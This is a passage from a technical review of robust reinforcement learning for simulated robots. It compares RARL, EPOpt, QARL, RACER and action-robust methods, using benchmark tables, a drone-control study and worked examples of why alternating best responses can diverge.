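Pinto and colleagues present RARL as another way to pursue the CVaR objective. EPOpt runs many episodes and trains only on the worst, whereas RARL uses an adversary to make the episodes bad, so the protagonist can learn from all of them. The adversary's maximum force takes the place of EPOpt's ε, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a lower percentile. At zero force, RARL reduces to plain reinforcement learning in the nominal environment, while an extremely strong adversary can make the task impossible.

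RARL's force limit corresponds only loosely to EPOpt's ε, because RARL has no distribution over environments and so its limit can't be converted into "the worst 10%". Adversarial training is more closely related to another risk measure, exponential utility, which gives low returns exponentially more weight. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the fact that the equilibrium of a game against a hypothetical adversary also yields the best policy under exponential utility. Its convergence analysis covers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

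Experimenters set the force limit for each robot by trial and error. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) used limits from 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum to 600 for a four-legged robot in a maze. Higher limits made the policies for sensitive robots collapse completely.

### Results on five simulated robots

For each robot, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies and 50 plain TRPO policies, each from a different seed. Both methods ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other robots. TRPO in the nominal environment was the only baseline. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation of the best policy from each method, tested without any disturbance.

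| Robot | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL improved performance by 7% on the half-cheetah and 8% on the walker, and made little difference on the other robots. These gains are unexpected because the caution of a robust method usually reduces performance when nothing goes wrong. The pushes may have helped TRPO find better gaits by moving the robot into states it would rarely reach by itself. But these figures come from the best of 50 training runs, so a single run will usually produce a worse policy. Across all 50 runs, RARL had the higher mean return on all four moving robots, and its results on Hopper varied much less from run to run.

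Pinto and colleagues show this reliability in percentile plots, but their percentiles measure something different from those in the EPOpt results. EPOpt's percentiles describe the spread of returns over test environments, while the RARL plots sort the 50 trained policies by their final return. The 10th percentile in a RARL plot is therefore roughly the fifth-worst training run. A higher 10th percentile means that fewer runs produced a bad policy, but it does not show how any one policy performs on a slippery floor.

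Three other tests do measure robustness. In one, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies did better than the TRPO policies, as one would expect given that they had trained against similar adversaries.

The other two tests are more demanding because they change physical parameters that stayed fixed during training. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum and the torso mass of the half-cheetah, Hopper and the walker, then varied ground friction for the last three. They left out the swimmer because changes in mass and friction barely affect it. In both sweeps, the TRPO policies' returns fell sharply as the parameter moved away from its training value, while the RARL policies' returns held up better. When they changed mass and friction together on Hopper and the half-cheetah, RARL scored higher for most combinations.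 They report these results as graphs, without a minimum or an average over the range.

The learned pushes also suggest why forces can stand in for friction. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the foot's grip. When Hopper was in the air, it pushed against the direction of travel. On the pendulum, if the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the same direction, so the cart had to speed up to stay underneath and risked running off the track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

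The experiments show that training with disturbances is better than training without them. They do not show that the disturbances must come from a learned adversary, because Pinto and colleagues did not compare RARL with random forces, domain randomization or EPOpt. In the EPOpt experiments on Hopper, random environments alone produced much of the improvement.

### Why alternating best responses can diverge

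RARL's training loop can move away from an equilibrium even if one exists and each phase finds the best possible response. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, illustrate this with a game where each player chooses a single number. The return is

f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy.

The protagonist chooses x to maximize f, the adversary chooses y to minimize it, and α is a positive constant. One can think of y as a sideways push and x as how far the robot leans. The return is higher when the lean and the push have the same sign, and α determines how strongly this affects the return.

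The point (0, 0) is an equilibrium, also called a saddle point. If y = 0, the return is −x², so the protagonist does best at x = 0. If x = 0, the return is y², so the adversary does best at y = 0.

The players now take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's last move. For a fixed y, the derivative of f with respect to x is −2x + αy, so the best x is (α/2)·y. For a fixed x, the adversary's best response is y = −(α/2)·x. One full round therefore multiplies y by −α²/4. At α = 1, y shrinks to a quarter of its size each round and the players approach the equilibrium. At α = 2 they cycle through the same moves forever, and above 2 they move further from it every round. The table shows their moves at α = 3, from a starting push of y = 1.

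| Move | x | y | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist responds | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Adversary responds | 1.5 | −2.25 | −7.31 |
| Protagonist responds | −3.38 | −2.25 | 16.45 |
| Adversary responds | −3.38 | 5.06 | −37.02 |

Each player improves its own result with every move it makes, but the protagonist becomes less robust. Its worst-case return, −3.25x², is 0 at x = 0 but has fallen to −37 after two rounds. Each time, the protagonist compensates strongly for the adversary's latest force, which leaves it vulnerable to a force from the opposite direction.

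A force limit keeps x and y from growing without bound, but they still cycle. If both must stay between −5 and 5, the players end up jumping between the two extremes. A robot policy trained this way could keep switching between resisting one kind of push and resisting another, so its robustness would depend on when training stopped.

Smaller moves solve the problem in this example. Akimoto (2021), in *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle*, analyses a procedure where both players move only a fraction η of the way towards their best responses. For this game, it converges if and only if

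η < 2/(1 + α²/4).

Akimoto treats RARL as the case η = 1, which converges only if α is below 2. At α = 3, convergence requires η below about 0.62. With η = 0.5, the players move from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.5) and then to (0.75, −0.31), and their distance from the equilibrium falls by about 10% per step.

In practice, RARL takes a limited number of TRPO updates per phase, so it does not always reach a best response. A short phase acts somewhat like a small η, but nobody knows the equivalent of α for a walking robot, so nobody knows how short the phases must be. Tanabe and colleagues add that early stopping leaves another source of instability, because the protagonist's estimates of future return do not take the adversary's behaviour as an input and so go out of date whenever the adversary changes. Their method, M2TD3, instead updates both players at the same time with small gradient steps.

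### Instability in linear systems

The same kind of failure occurs in linear-quadratic control, a basic test case in control theory. There, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squares. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar found that RARL's greedy alternation can easily destabilize such a system. Complicated neural networks therefore can't be the only cause of RARL's instability.

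An adversary destabilizes a system when its forces make deviations from the target grow instead of shrink. For example, a controller might reduce any deviation by 10% per step, multiplying it by 0.9. If the adversary learns to add a push equal to 0.2 times the deviation, the factor becomes 1.1, and the deviation grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The protagonist then has to learn from episodes in which the system is out of control.

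Zhang and colleagues proposed alternatives with stability guarantees. A NeurIPS review describes their approach as a double loop of policy-gradient updates that keeps the controller robustly stabilizing throughout training. The reviewer adds that few practical systems are linear everywhere, so the guarantee does not extend to a hopping robot.

For neural-network policies, a suitable equilibrium may not exist. Huang, Xu and colleagues note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) that the max-min and min-max values of the game generally differ when the players are neural networks. For example, suppose a robot can lean left or right, an adversary can push left or right, and the return is 1 if the directions match and −1 otherwise. Whichever player commits second can respond to the other's choice, so the robot gets −1 if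 it commits first and 1 if it commits second. In practice the policy commits first, because engineers finish training it before it meets real-world conditions.

### Random strategies

If the robot in this example leans left or right with equal probability, its expected return is 0 whatever the adversary does, so the adversary can do no better than push at random too. This pair of random choices is a mixed equilibrium.

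MixedNE-LD, which Kamalaruban and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for equilibria of this kind. Whereas ordinary training follows the gradient to one set of network weights per player, MixedNE-LD adds random noise to every gradient step, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The weights therefore keep moving through a region of good solutions, and each player in effect samples from a distribution of policies. The noise also helps the weights escape poor local solutions.

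Later tests by other groups give mixed results. Reddi and colleagues compared MixedNE-LD and several other methods on 15 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. They trained every protagonist with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for random actions to the reward. They measured resistance to attack by training a new adversary against each finished policy, and robustness to changed dynamics by averaging the return over variations in properties such as mass and friction, without an adversary. The table gives both results relative to plain SAC.

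| Method | Return against a new adversary | Average return under changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Hand-set force curriculum (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Bounded-rationality curriculum (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

MixedNE-LD doubled RARL's gain under changed dynamics but lost more against a new adversary. Part of this difference may come from the set-up, because the adversary in MixedNE-LD and CAT disturbs the protagonist's own actions, while the other adversaries push on the robot from outside. The tested attack therefore may not have resembled the one MixedNE-LD trained against. The right-hand column is also an average, so a policy can score high there and still do badly under the worst combination of mass and friction.

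### Adversaries that start out weak

The three curricula in the table assume that an untrained robot cannot learn much while a skilled adversary keeps knocking it over. CAT, by Sheng and colleagues (2022), limits the adversary's strength at first. In the version that Reddi and colleagues tested, the adversary can apply no force for the first fifth of training. Its limit then rises steadily, reaching full strength four-fifths of the way through training.

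Quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), Reddi and colleagues' own method, leaves the force limit alone and makes the adversary's choices more random. The probability that the adversary chooses an action a² is proportional to

exp(−J(s, a²)/τ),

where J is the protagonist's expected return after that action and τ is a parameter called the temperature. Game theorists call the resulting equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium, and the imperfect choices bounded rationality.

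Suppose the adversary has two possible pushes. One leaves the protagonist with a return of 200, and the other, more harmful, leaves it with 100. At τ = 1,000, the adversary chooses the more harmful push about 52% of the time. At τ = 100 it does so 73% of the time, and at τ = 10 nearly always. As τ approaches zero, the game approaches the one RARL uses from the start.

QARL starts at a high temperature and lowers it automatically. It draws temperatures from a distribution and moves that distribution towards zero in limited steps, as long as the protagonist's expected return stays above a threshold. If the return drops below the threshold, the temperature stays level or rises until the protagonist recovers. The measured temperature followed this pattern on a hopping task that is prone to instability.

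QARL was the only method in the comparison to beat plain SAC on both measures. The automatic force curriculum uses the same scheme as QARL but raises the force limit instead of lowering the temperature, and it did worse than SAC on both measures. This suggests that QARL's advantage does not come merely from starting with an easy opponent. A weak adversary that always pushes in the most harmful direction may still teach the protagonist to expect one kind of push, while a random adversary exposes it to many.

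In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from the side. Training with RARL converged to a poor policy. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and walk with the others, and it withstood winds up to four times as strong as those in training.

### Adversaries that avoid hopeless situations

A curriculum delays the strongest attacks, but the fully trained adversary still does best if it makes the task impossible. Huang and colleagues change its objective to prevent this. Their adversary maximizes

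β·(−return) + (1 − β)·V*,

where V* is the highest return that any policy could achieve under the adversary's disturbances. They estimate V* by training a third agent under the same disturbances.

Suppose one disturbance pins the robot to the ground, so that every policy earns 0. Under another, the current policy earns 1,000 but a better one could earn 3,000. RARL's adversary would choose the first. An adversary with β = 0.5 scores the first at 0 and the second at 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,000, so it chooses the second, from which the protagonist can learn. Huang and colleagues report more stable training and better robustness than existing methods on robot control and highway merging. The third agent requires extra computation, and the protagonist's update uses second derivatives, which are slow to compute for large networks.

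In 2019, Pan and colleagues introduced risk-averse RARL (RARARL), which makes the players sensitive to risk. It trains several networks to estimate the value of each action. The protagonist avoids actions for which the estimates differ widely, because the method treats this variation as a sign of danger.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, which measures danger directly from the robot's state. For the walker, the danger score rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans too far or moves too fast. The adversary's reward is the negative of the sum of the protagonist's reward and this score, so the adversary loses reward when the robot is close to falling and has less incentive to push it over. In a test on the walker, weaker attacks in dangerous states led to higher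 returns than attacks that ignored danger, while stronger attacks in those states severely destabilized training.

RACER also changes how the players estimate future return. SAC trains two estimators, called critics, and uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Wu and colleagues argue that attacks make the critics disagree more. If they estimate 100 and 60, SAC uses 60 even though the average is 80, and large gaps can make it systematically too pessimistic. RACER adds a small penalty on the squared difference between the critics' estimates, divided by the typical size of those estimates.

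Wu and colleagues tested RACER on four tasks with five seeds each, against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations. The SAC scores come from tests without an adversary, so they do not measure how SAC would perform against one.

| Method | Walker, running | Hopper, standing | Half-cheetah, running | Cart-pole, balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
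| SAC (no adversary) | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but its lead over the next-best adversarial method is always less than 1.5 standard errors, and five seeds are too few for such variable results. Wu and colleagues also tuned the strength of the critic penalty on the same four tasks, and its effect was erratic. For the walker, the average return under changed dynamics was 214 without the penalty, 264 at the chosen strength and 205 at ten times that strength.

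The table also weakens the case for QARL, which scores within 10% of RARL on all four tasks. A difference in implementation is unlikely to explain this result, because Wu and colleagues followed the settings of Reddi and colleagues and built on their code. However, the table covers only four of the original 15 tasks and does not include changes in mass and friction, where QARL's reported gain was largest.

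### An application to fixed-wing aircraft

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) compares controllers trained against a learned adversary with controllers trained under random disturbances of the same size. The original RARL experiments did not include this comparison. The controllers flew a simulated 4.9 kg drone along figure-eight paths in winds of up to 7 metres per second, plus gusts.

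The adversary changes six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces and turning moments that the air exerts on the drone. This is close to RARL's original idea, because changing a force coefficient acts like applying an extra force. At the drone's normal airspeed of 21 metres per second, a change of 0.01 in a force coefficient adds about 1.8 newtons, while the drone weighs about 48 newtons. Marquis and colleagues used flight data to limit the size and speed of these changes, so the adversary's strength had a physical basis and it could not switch from one extreme to the other in a single step.

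They trained four policies with each method for 100 and for 500 iterations, using PPO. Each policy then flew 1,000 test flights against an adversary trained to disrupt a separate, conventional controller, so the test did not target any learned policy's weaknesses. The errors are distances from the path, averaged over the four policies.

| Training | Iterations | Mean error | Maximum error in a flight |
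|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random disturbances | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 500 iterations, adversarial training reduced the mean error by 15% and the maximum error by 27% compared with random disturbances. All four adversarial policies had a lower maximum error than the best policy trained with random disturbances. The 500-iteration adversarial policies rarely strayed more than 15 m from the path, while the others occasionally reached 25 m.

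After 100 iterations, however, the adversarial policies performed worst. Marquis and colleagues suggest that these policies had not yet converged, because they had to learn to fly while the adversary was also learning. A comparison that stopped at 100 iterations would have favored random disturbances.

Adversarial training also uses about twice as much simulation per iteration, since each player collects its own data. The extra simulation probably does not explain the result at 500 iterations, because five times as much training with random disturbances did not reduce the errors.

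Marquis and colleagues then trained another adversarial policy for 1,000 iterations and compared it with the conventional controller. Under adversarial disturbances, the adversarial policy had a mean error of 2.77 m, compared with 5.96 m for the conventional controller. Under random disturbances, the mean errors were 2.29 m and 4.98 m, respectively. All the flights were simulated, and Marquis and colleagues caution that other designs and settings could produce different outcomes.

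## Independent tests of EPOpt against plain reinforcement learning

EPOpt's results on Hopper and the half-cheetah came from its inventors, who used only one base learner, TRPO. Other groups soon tried the method with different learners and on different tasks. The broadest of these tests is *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018). It mainly concluded that ordinary algorithms generalize better than methods designed for the purpose, including EPOpt, but its detailed results were more mixed. EPOpt considerably improved one ordinary algorithm but learned almost nothing when combined with another. Part of this difference is explained by how training data was allocated in the benchmark.

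### Interpolation and extrapolation

Packer and colleagues used six simulated tasks. Four are small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum). The other two are versions of Hopper and the half-cheetah. Each task has three versions:

- **Default:** every dynamics parameter keeps its usual value.
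- **Random:** at the start of each episode, the simulator draws every parameter uniformly from a range around that value.
- **Extreme:** the simulator draws every parameter from just outside that range, either above or below it.

For Hopper, the ranges are as follows. Power is a factor that multiplies the motor forces.

| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1 |
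| Torso density | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750 or 1250 to 1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the extreme version, all three parameters lie outside the random range, so a robot may have weak motors, a dense torso and stiff joints together.

Packer and colleagues trained policies on each version and tested them on each version, then condensed the nine results into three scores. "Default" means training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the success rates on three harder tests: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. A single low rate reduces this score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, rates of 80%, 40% and 10% give 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%, and one rate of zero makes the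 whole score zero.

The interpolation score is the most useful one for judging EPOpt. An ordinary algorithm that trains on the random version is doing domain randomization, so the comparison is between learning from all episodes and concentrating on the worst. The default score and two of the three parts of the extrapolation score come from policies trained in one fixed environment. There, EPOpt can select only unlucky episodes, not the hard environments it was designed to select.

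All scores are success rates, the share of test episodes in which the policy reaches a set goal. Hopper and the half-cheetah have to walk 20 metres. Packer and colleagues preferred the success rate to the return because a heavier torso uses more energy, which changes the reward even if the robot walks just as well. A slow, careful gait counts as much as a fast one if it covers the distance within the episode, which should suit EPOpt. Acrobot and MountainCar, however, have to reach their goals within 80 and 110 steps respectively.

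A success rate over random environments is still an average, so a policy that fails in the worst 5% of environments and succeeds in the rest scores 95%. Packer and colleagues reported neither the minimum nor the CVaR, so their benchmark does not measure the objective that EPOpt maximizes.

### Results with two base learners

Packer and colleagues used PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C) as the ordinary algorithms and also built EPOpt on top of each. A2C updates its policy every few steps using a learned estimate of future reward. Every method was trained for 15,000 episodes and then tested on 1,000. The table gives success rates for feed-forward networks, whose output depends only on the current state, with standard deviations over five runs.

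| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 ± 6.1 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 63.7 ± 2.1 |
| PPO | 78.2 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 6.7 | 48.4 ± 3.2 |
| EPOpt on A2C | 2.5 ± 2.9 | 7.7 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 1.6 |
| EPOpt on PPO | 85.4 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 6.6 | 59.3 ± 5.8 |

EPOpt raised PPO's interpolation score by 15 points to 85%, the highest in the benchmark, and its extrapolation score by 11 points. But plain A2C extrapolated better than EPOpt on PPO, and EPOpt on A2C rarely succeeded.

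EPOpt's advantage over plain PPO also disappeared when Packer and colleagues switched to recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. With these networks, EPOpt on PPO scored 15% on interpolation, plain PPO 41% and plain A2C 72%. RL², which uses such a memory to adapt to each environment, reached 46% at best. The conclusion in favour of ordinary algorithms rests on all these combinations together, since EPOpt did better than plain PPO when both used feed-forward networks.

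The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Interpolation: A2C | PPO | EPOpt on PPO | Extrapolation: A2C | PPO | EPOpt on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 72.9 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| MountainCar | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Pendulum | 99.9 | 31.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
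| Half-cheetah | 92.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 11.0 | 39.7 | 80.8 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

Almost all of EPOpt's gain in interpolation comes from Pendulum and Hopper. On Pendulum, plain PPO scored 0% even in the default version, so it had not learned the task. Without Pendulum, the average extrapolation scores are 58% for A2C, 58% for PPO and 60% for EPOpt with PPO. A2C's lead over EPOpt in extrapolation, and most of EPOpt's lead over PPO, therefore depend on Pendulum alone.

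Hopper is the better evidence for EPOpt, because PPO learned to walk there, scoring 86% in the default version. EPOpt doubled PPO's interpolation score, but its results varied widely between runs. In the default version it averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 48 points, which is about what two complete failures in five runs would produce.

On MountainCar, every method in the table scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation, so extreme settings are not always more difficult. Packer and colleagues explain that much of the extreme range combines a strong push with a light car, so the car gets up the hill in a few steps.

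### Only 500 episodes of tail training

In this benchmark, EPOpt ran 15,000 episodes in 150 iterations of 100 episodes each. It kept ε at 1 for the first 100 iterations and then lowered it to 0.1. EPOpt therefore differed from domain randomization only in the last 50 iterations, when it simulated 5,000 episodes and learned from 500 of them, 10 per update.

The original Hopper experiments used 24 episodes per update in the tail phase, nearly five times as many as in the tests by Packer and colleagues. Packer and colleagues thus tested a short and noisy version of the method, and a longer tail phase might have given different results.

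During warm-up, which made up two thirds of training, EPOpt on PPO was the same as PPO with very large batches. Each warm-up update used 100 Pendulum episodes of 200 steps, or 20,000 steps in total, while plain PPO updated after 128, 256 or 512 steps. Larger batches give less noisy updates, and that alone could explain why EPOpt learned Pendulum when PPO did not.

The results on the default version of Pendulum support this explanation. EPOpt scored 100% and PPO 0%. Every training episode had the same dynamics, so the selection of hard environments cannot explain the difference. The benchmark did not include a run of PPO with 100-episode batches and ε = 1 throughout, which would have separated the effect of the batches from that of the selection.

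### Why EPOpt failed with A2C

Packer and colleagues noticed that EPOpt helped only on Pendulum, Hopper and the half-cheetah, the three tasks where actions are continuous forces rather than choices between a few options. They inferred that continuous actions are important for its success. But EPOpt on A2C, with feed-forward networks, scored 0% on those three tasks, so continuous actions alone are not enough for EPOpt to succeed.

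The number of updates is a more likely cause. Training on Pendulum takes 3 million steps. A2C updates its network every 5, 10 or 15 steps, so it makes at least 200,000 updates if it runs one simulation at a time. EPOpt collects 100 complete episodes before updating. If it makes one update per batch, as A2C normally does, it makes only 150 during training. This affects PPO much less because it goes over each batch several times in small portions.

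Packer and colleagues also searched more hyperparameter settings for some methods than for others. Hyperparameters are values, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter chooses before training. For each method, they searched a grid of settings and kept the one with the highest success rate on the version used for training. They repeated the entire search five times, for a total of 49,410 combinations of training and testing. With feed-forward networks, the grid contained 36 settings for A2C, 9 for PPO, 12 for EPOpt on A2C and only 3 for EPOpt on PPO. The number of episodes per iteration and the schedule for ε stayed fixed. The larger grid favoured plain A2C, because trying more settings gives a method a better chance of a high score.

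EPOpt on A2C used learning rates ten times higher than plain A2C. That would help compensate for fewer updates, but not for a thousand times fewer. EPOpt can in principle use any base learner, but one that relies on many small updates apparently needs a different implementation, such as one that splits the selected episodes into many small batches.

### EPOpt, RARL and TRPO on a balancing task

A longer tail phase did not fix EPOpt's poor results in Treede's master's thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*. The thesis compared EPOpt, RARL and plain TRPO on one task, with TRPO as the base learner for all three. A simulated robot arm holds a plate with a ball on it and has to bring the ball to the centre and keep it there. The policy controls the plate's tilt in two directions.

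For EPOpt, Treede varied the ball's mass, radius, sliding friction, rolling friction and centre of mass. One version used ε = 1 throughout, with 120 episodes per iteration. The other switched to ε = 0.1 after 100 iterations and used 240 episodes per iteration, as in the original Hopper experiments. The benchmark of Packer and colleagues did not include this comparison.

Switching to training on only the worst tenth of episodes lowered the average return. It also failed to raise the average over the worst tenth, which EPOpt is meant to improve, in about 300 further iterations. In tests with altered balls, the policy trained on all episodes (ε = 1) generally did better.

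Treede first suspected that the worst episodes might be those where the ball's random starting position was awkward, rather than those with a difficult ball. With a fixed starting position, the final return at ε = 0.1 was much higher, but the average over the worst tenth still fell during training. The starting position therefore does not fully explain the fall, and the thesis does not identify another cause.

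For RARL, the adversary pushed the ball along one axis of the plate. Treede tried force limits from 0.001 to 1 newton. At 1 newton, about a third of the ball's weight, the protagonist learned nothing useful. The best limit was 0.01 newtons, roughly the force on the ball when the plate tilts by a fifth of a degree.

Plain TRPO, trained on a single ball, was already fairly robust. Changing the ball's mass did not affect its performance, and changing the radius hardly affected it. EPOpt and RARL each did better than plain TRPO on some balls and worse on others, in nearly opposite ways.

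| Change in the ball | EPOpt | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| More rolling friction | Stops short of the centre | Gets close to the centre |
| Less rolling friction | Succeeds | Fails |
| Higher centre of mass | Gets close to the centre | Fails |
| Lower centre of mass | Stops short of the centre | Gets close to the centre |

EPOpt produced a cautious policy that tilts the plate gently. This works for a ball that rolls easily but may not get a sluggish ball moving. RARL produced a more forceful policy because its adversary learned to push the ball away from the centre, so the protagonist had to push back harder. The adversary's push resembles extra friction, so the policy could handle sluggish balls but overshot with ones that roll easily.

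The distribution of training balls probably contributed to EPOpt's caution. Rolling friction had a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.07, with negative values cut off at zero. If the simulator set negative draws to zero, roughly a quarter or more of the balls had no rolling friction. Treede suggests centring the friction values above the measured ones to make the policy less cautious.

The thesis also tested a simpler alternative, TRPO with random noise added to the ball's position and speed at every step. Its return stayed fairly constant across different balls, but the ball never came to rest, because a policy trained under constant noise cannot learn that a still ball on a level plate stays still. This policy would have looked like the most robust of the four if they had been compared only on return.

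These results come from one task and a few training runs per method. According to the abstract, all the learned policies also worked in the real world, but the results chapter contains only simulations.

### How much a plain learner can vary

Differences between plain learners can be as large as the gains from robust training. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested several algorithms on five simulated tasks with 12 training runs each. They did not test EPOpt, but they did include domain randomization and several simple changes to PPO:

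- a smaller network, with 16 instead of 64 units in each hidden layer;
- an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random;
- adversarial noise in the observations during training.

They then changed dynamics parameters such as mass, friction, gravity and wind at the start of each test episode. They measured the return under increasingly large changes and used the area under the resulting curve as the score, so a higher score means a better average return across mild and severe changes.

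| Task | PPO | TRPO | PPO with domain randomization | PPO with smaller network | PPO with entropy bonus | PPO with adversarial observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2114 | 2648 | 2233 | 2316 | 3272 | 1086 |
| Hopper | 1640 | 1623 | 1940 | 1970 | 1780 | 1186 |
| Half-cheetah | 1871 | 2265 | 3748 | 3035 | 2678 | 2035 |
| Pendulum | 942 | 676 | 999 | 999 | 1000 | 406 |
| Double pendulum | 7014 | 6104 | 8174 | 8032 | 7437 | 6667 |

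Domain randomization raised the score on all five tasks, and the increase was statistically significant on all but the walker. But a smaller network and an entropy bonus each also raised it on all five, even though those policies trained only in the nominal environment. On the walker, replacing PPO with TRPO helped more than randomizing the dynamics. Training with adversarial observations lowered the score on four tasks, which is less surprising because it prepares a policy for false sensor readings, not for a heavier body.

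The size of the changes in training also matters. On the walker, Zhao and colleagues compared PPO trained in the nominal environment with PPO trained on moderately varied dynamics. With domain randomization, the return was 3,418 instead of 3,725 in the nominal environment, and 2,985 instead of 3,229 under changes of the same size as in training. Under changes twice as large, the two policies performed equally well. These differences could be due to chance, given the variation between runs, but they show no sign of a benefit from domain randomization.

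In their benchmark, where A2C performed strongly, Packer and colleagues tuned the entropy bonus for A2C but not for PPO or for EPOpt on PPO. If the bonus helps a policy cope with changed dynamics, as it did in all five of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, some of A2C's advantage may have come from this tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also question the usual practice of choosing a method by its training return. Across seven variants of PPO, training return correlated negatively with robustness score in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. With only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only three did, all for noise in observations or actions. For changed dynamics, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to +0.32, too weak to establish a general rule.

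On the walker, robustness rose with the training return at first, then declined as PPO continued to train. A comparison between a plain learner and a robust method can therefore depend on when training stops, even if both train for the same number of episodes.

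## Adversaries that disturb actions, alone and in populations

EPOpt requires the experimenter to choose a distribution of masses and frictions, and RARL requires them to choose where the adversary pushes. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided both choices by letting the adversary act through the robot's own motors. The experimenter sets one number, α, that determines how much control the adversary has. This makes the method easy to apply to a new robot, but it prepares the policy only for disturbances that the motors could produce.

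### Two ways to disturb an action

Tessler and colleagues define two versions of the problem. In both, the agent chooses an action a, the adversary chooses an action ā from the same range, and the agent tries to maximize its return against the worst adversary.

- **Probabilistic (PR-MDP):** at every step, the robot carries out ā with probability α and a otherwise.
- **Noisy (NR-MDP):** at every step, the robot carries out the mixture (1 − α)·a + α·ā.

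Suppose α is 0.1, the agent commands full torque forwards (+1) and the adversary commands full torque backwards (−1). In the probabilistic version, the motor runs forwards at full torque in 90% of steps and backwards at full torque in the other 10%. In the noisy version, it runs forwards at 0.8 in every step. The average torque is 0.8 in both cases. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to sudden pushes and the noisy version to a constant opposing force, such as the effect of a heavier body.

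An action adversary can imitate any change that amounts to extra torque at the joints, such as weak motors or stiff joints, within its limit. It can imitate a heavier torso only in part, and only while the foot is on the ground and the leg carries the load. In the air, joint torques act between parts of the robot and can't alter the path of its centre of mass, so the adversary can't reproduce a gust of wind that blows a jumping hopper backwards. It can weaken the push-off but can't make the floor slippery, so a foot that pushes hard still grips.

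### Why a fixed policy may not be enough

In the probabilistic version, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so neither player's best action depends on what the other is choosing at that moment. The value of a state under the best play by both sides is

v(s) = (1 − α)·maxₐ Q(s, a) + α·minₐ Q(s, a),

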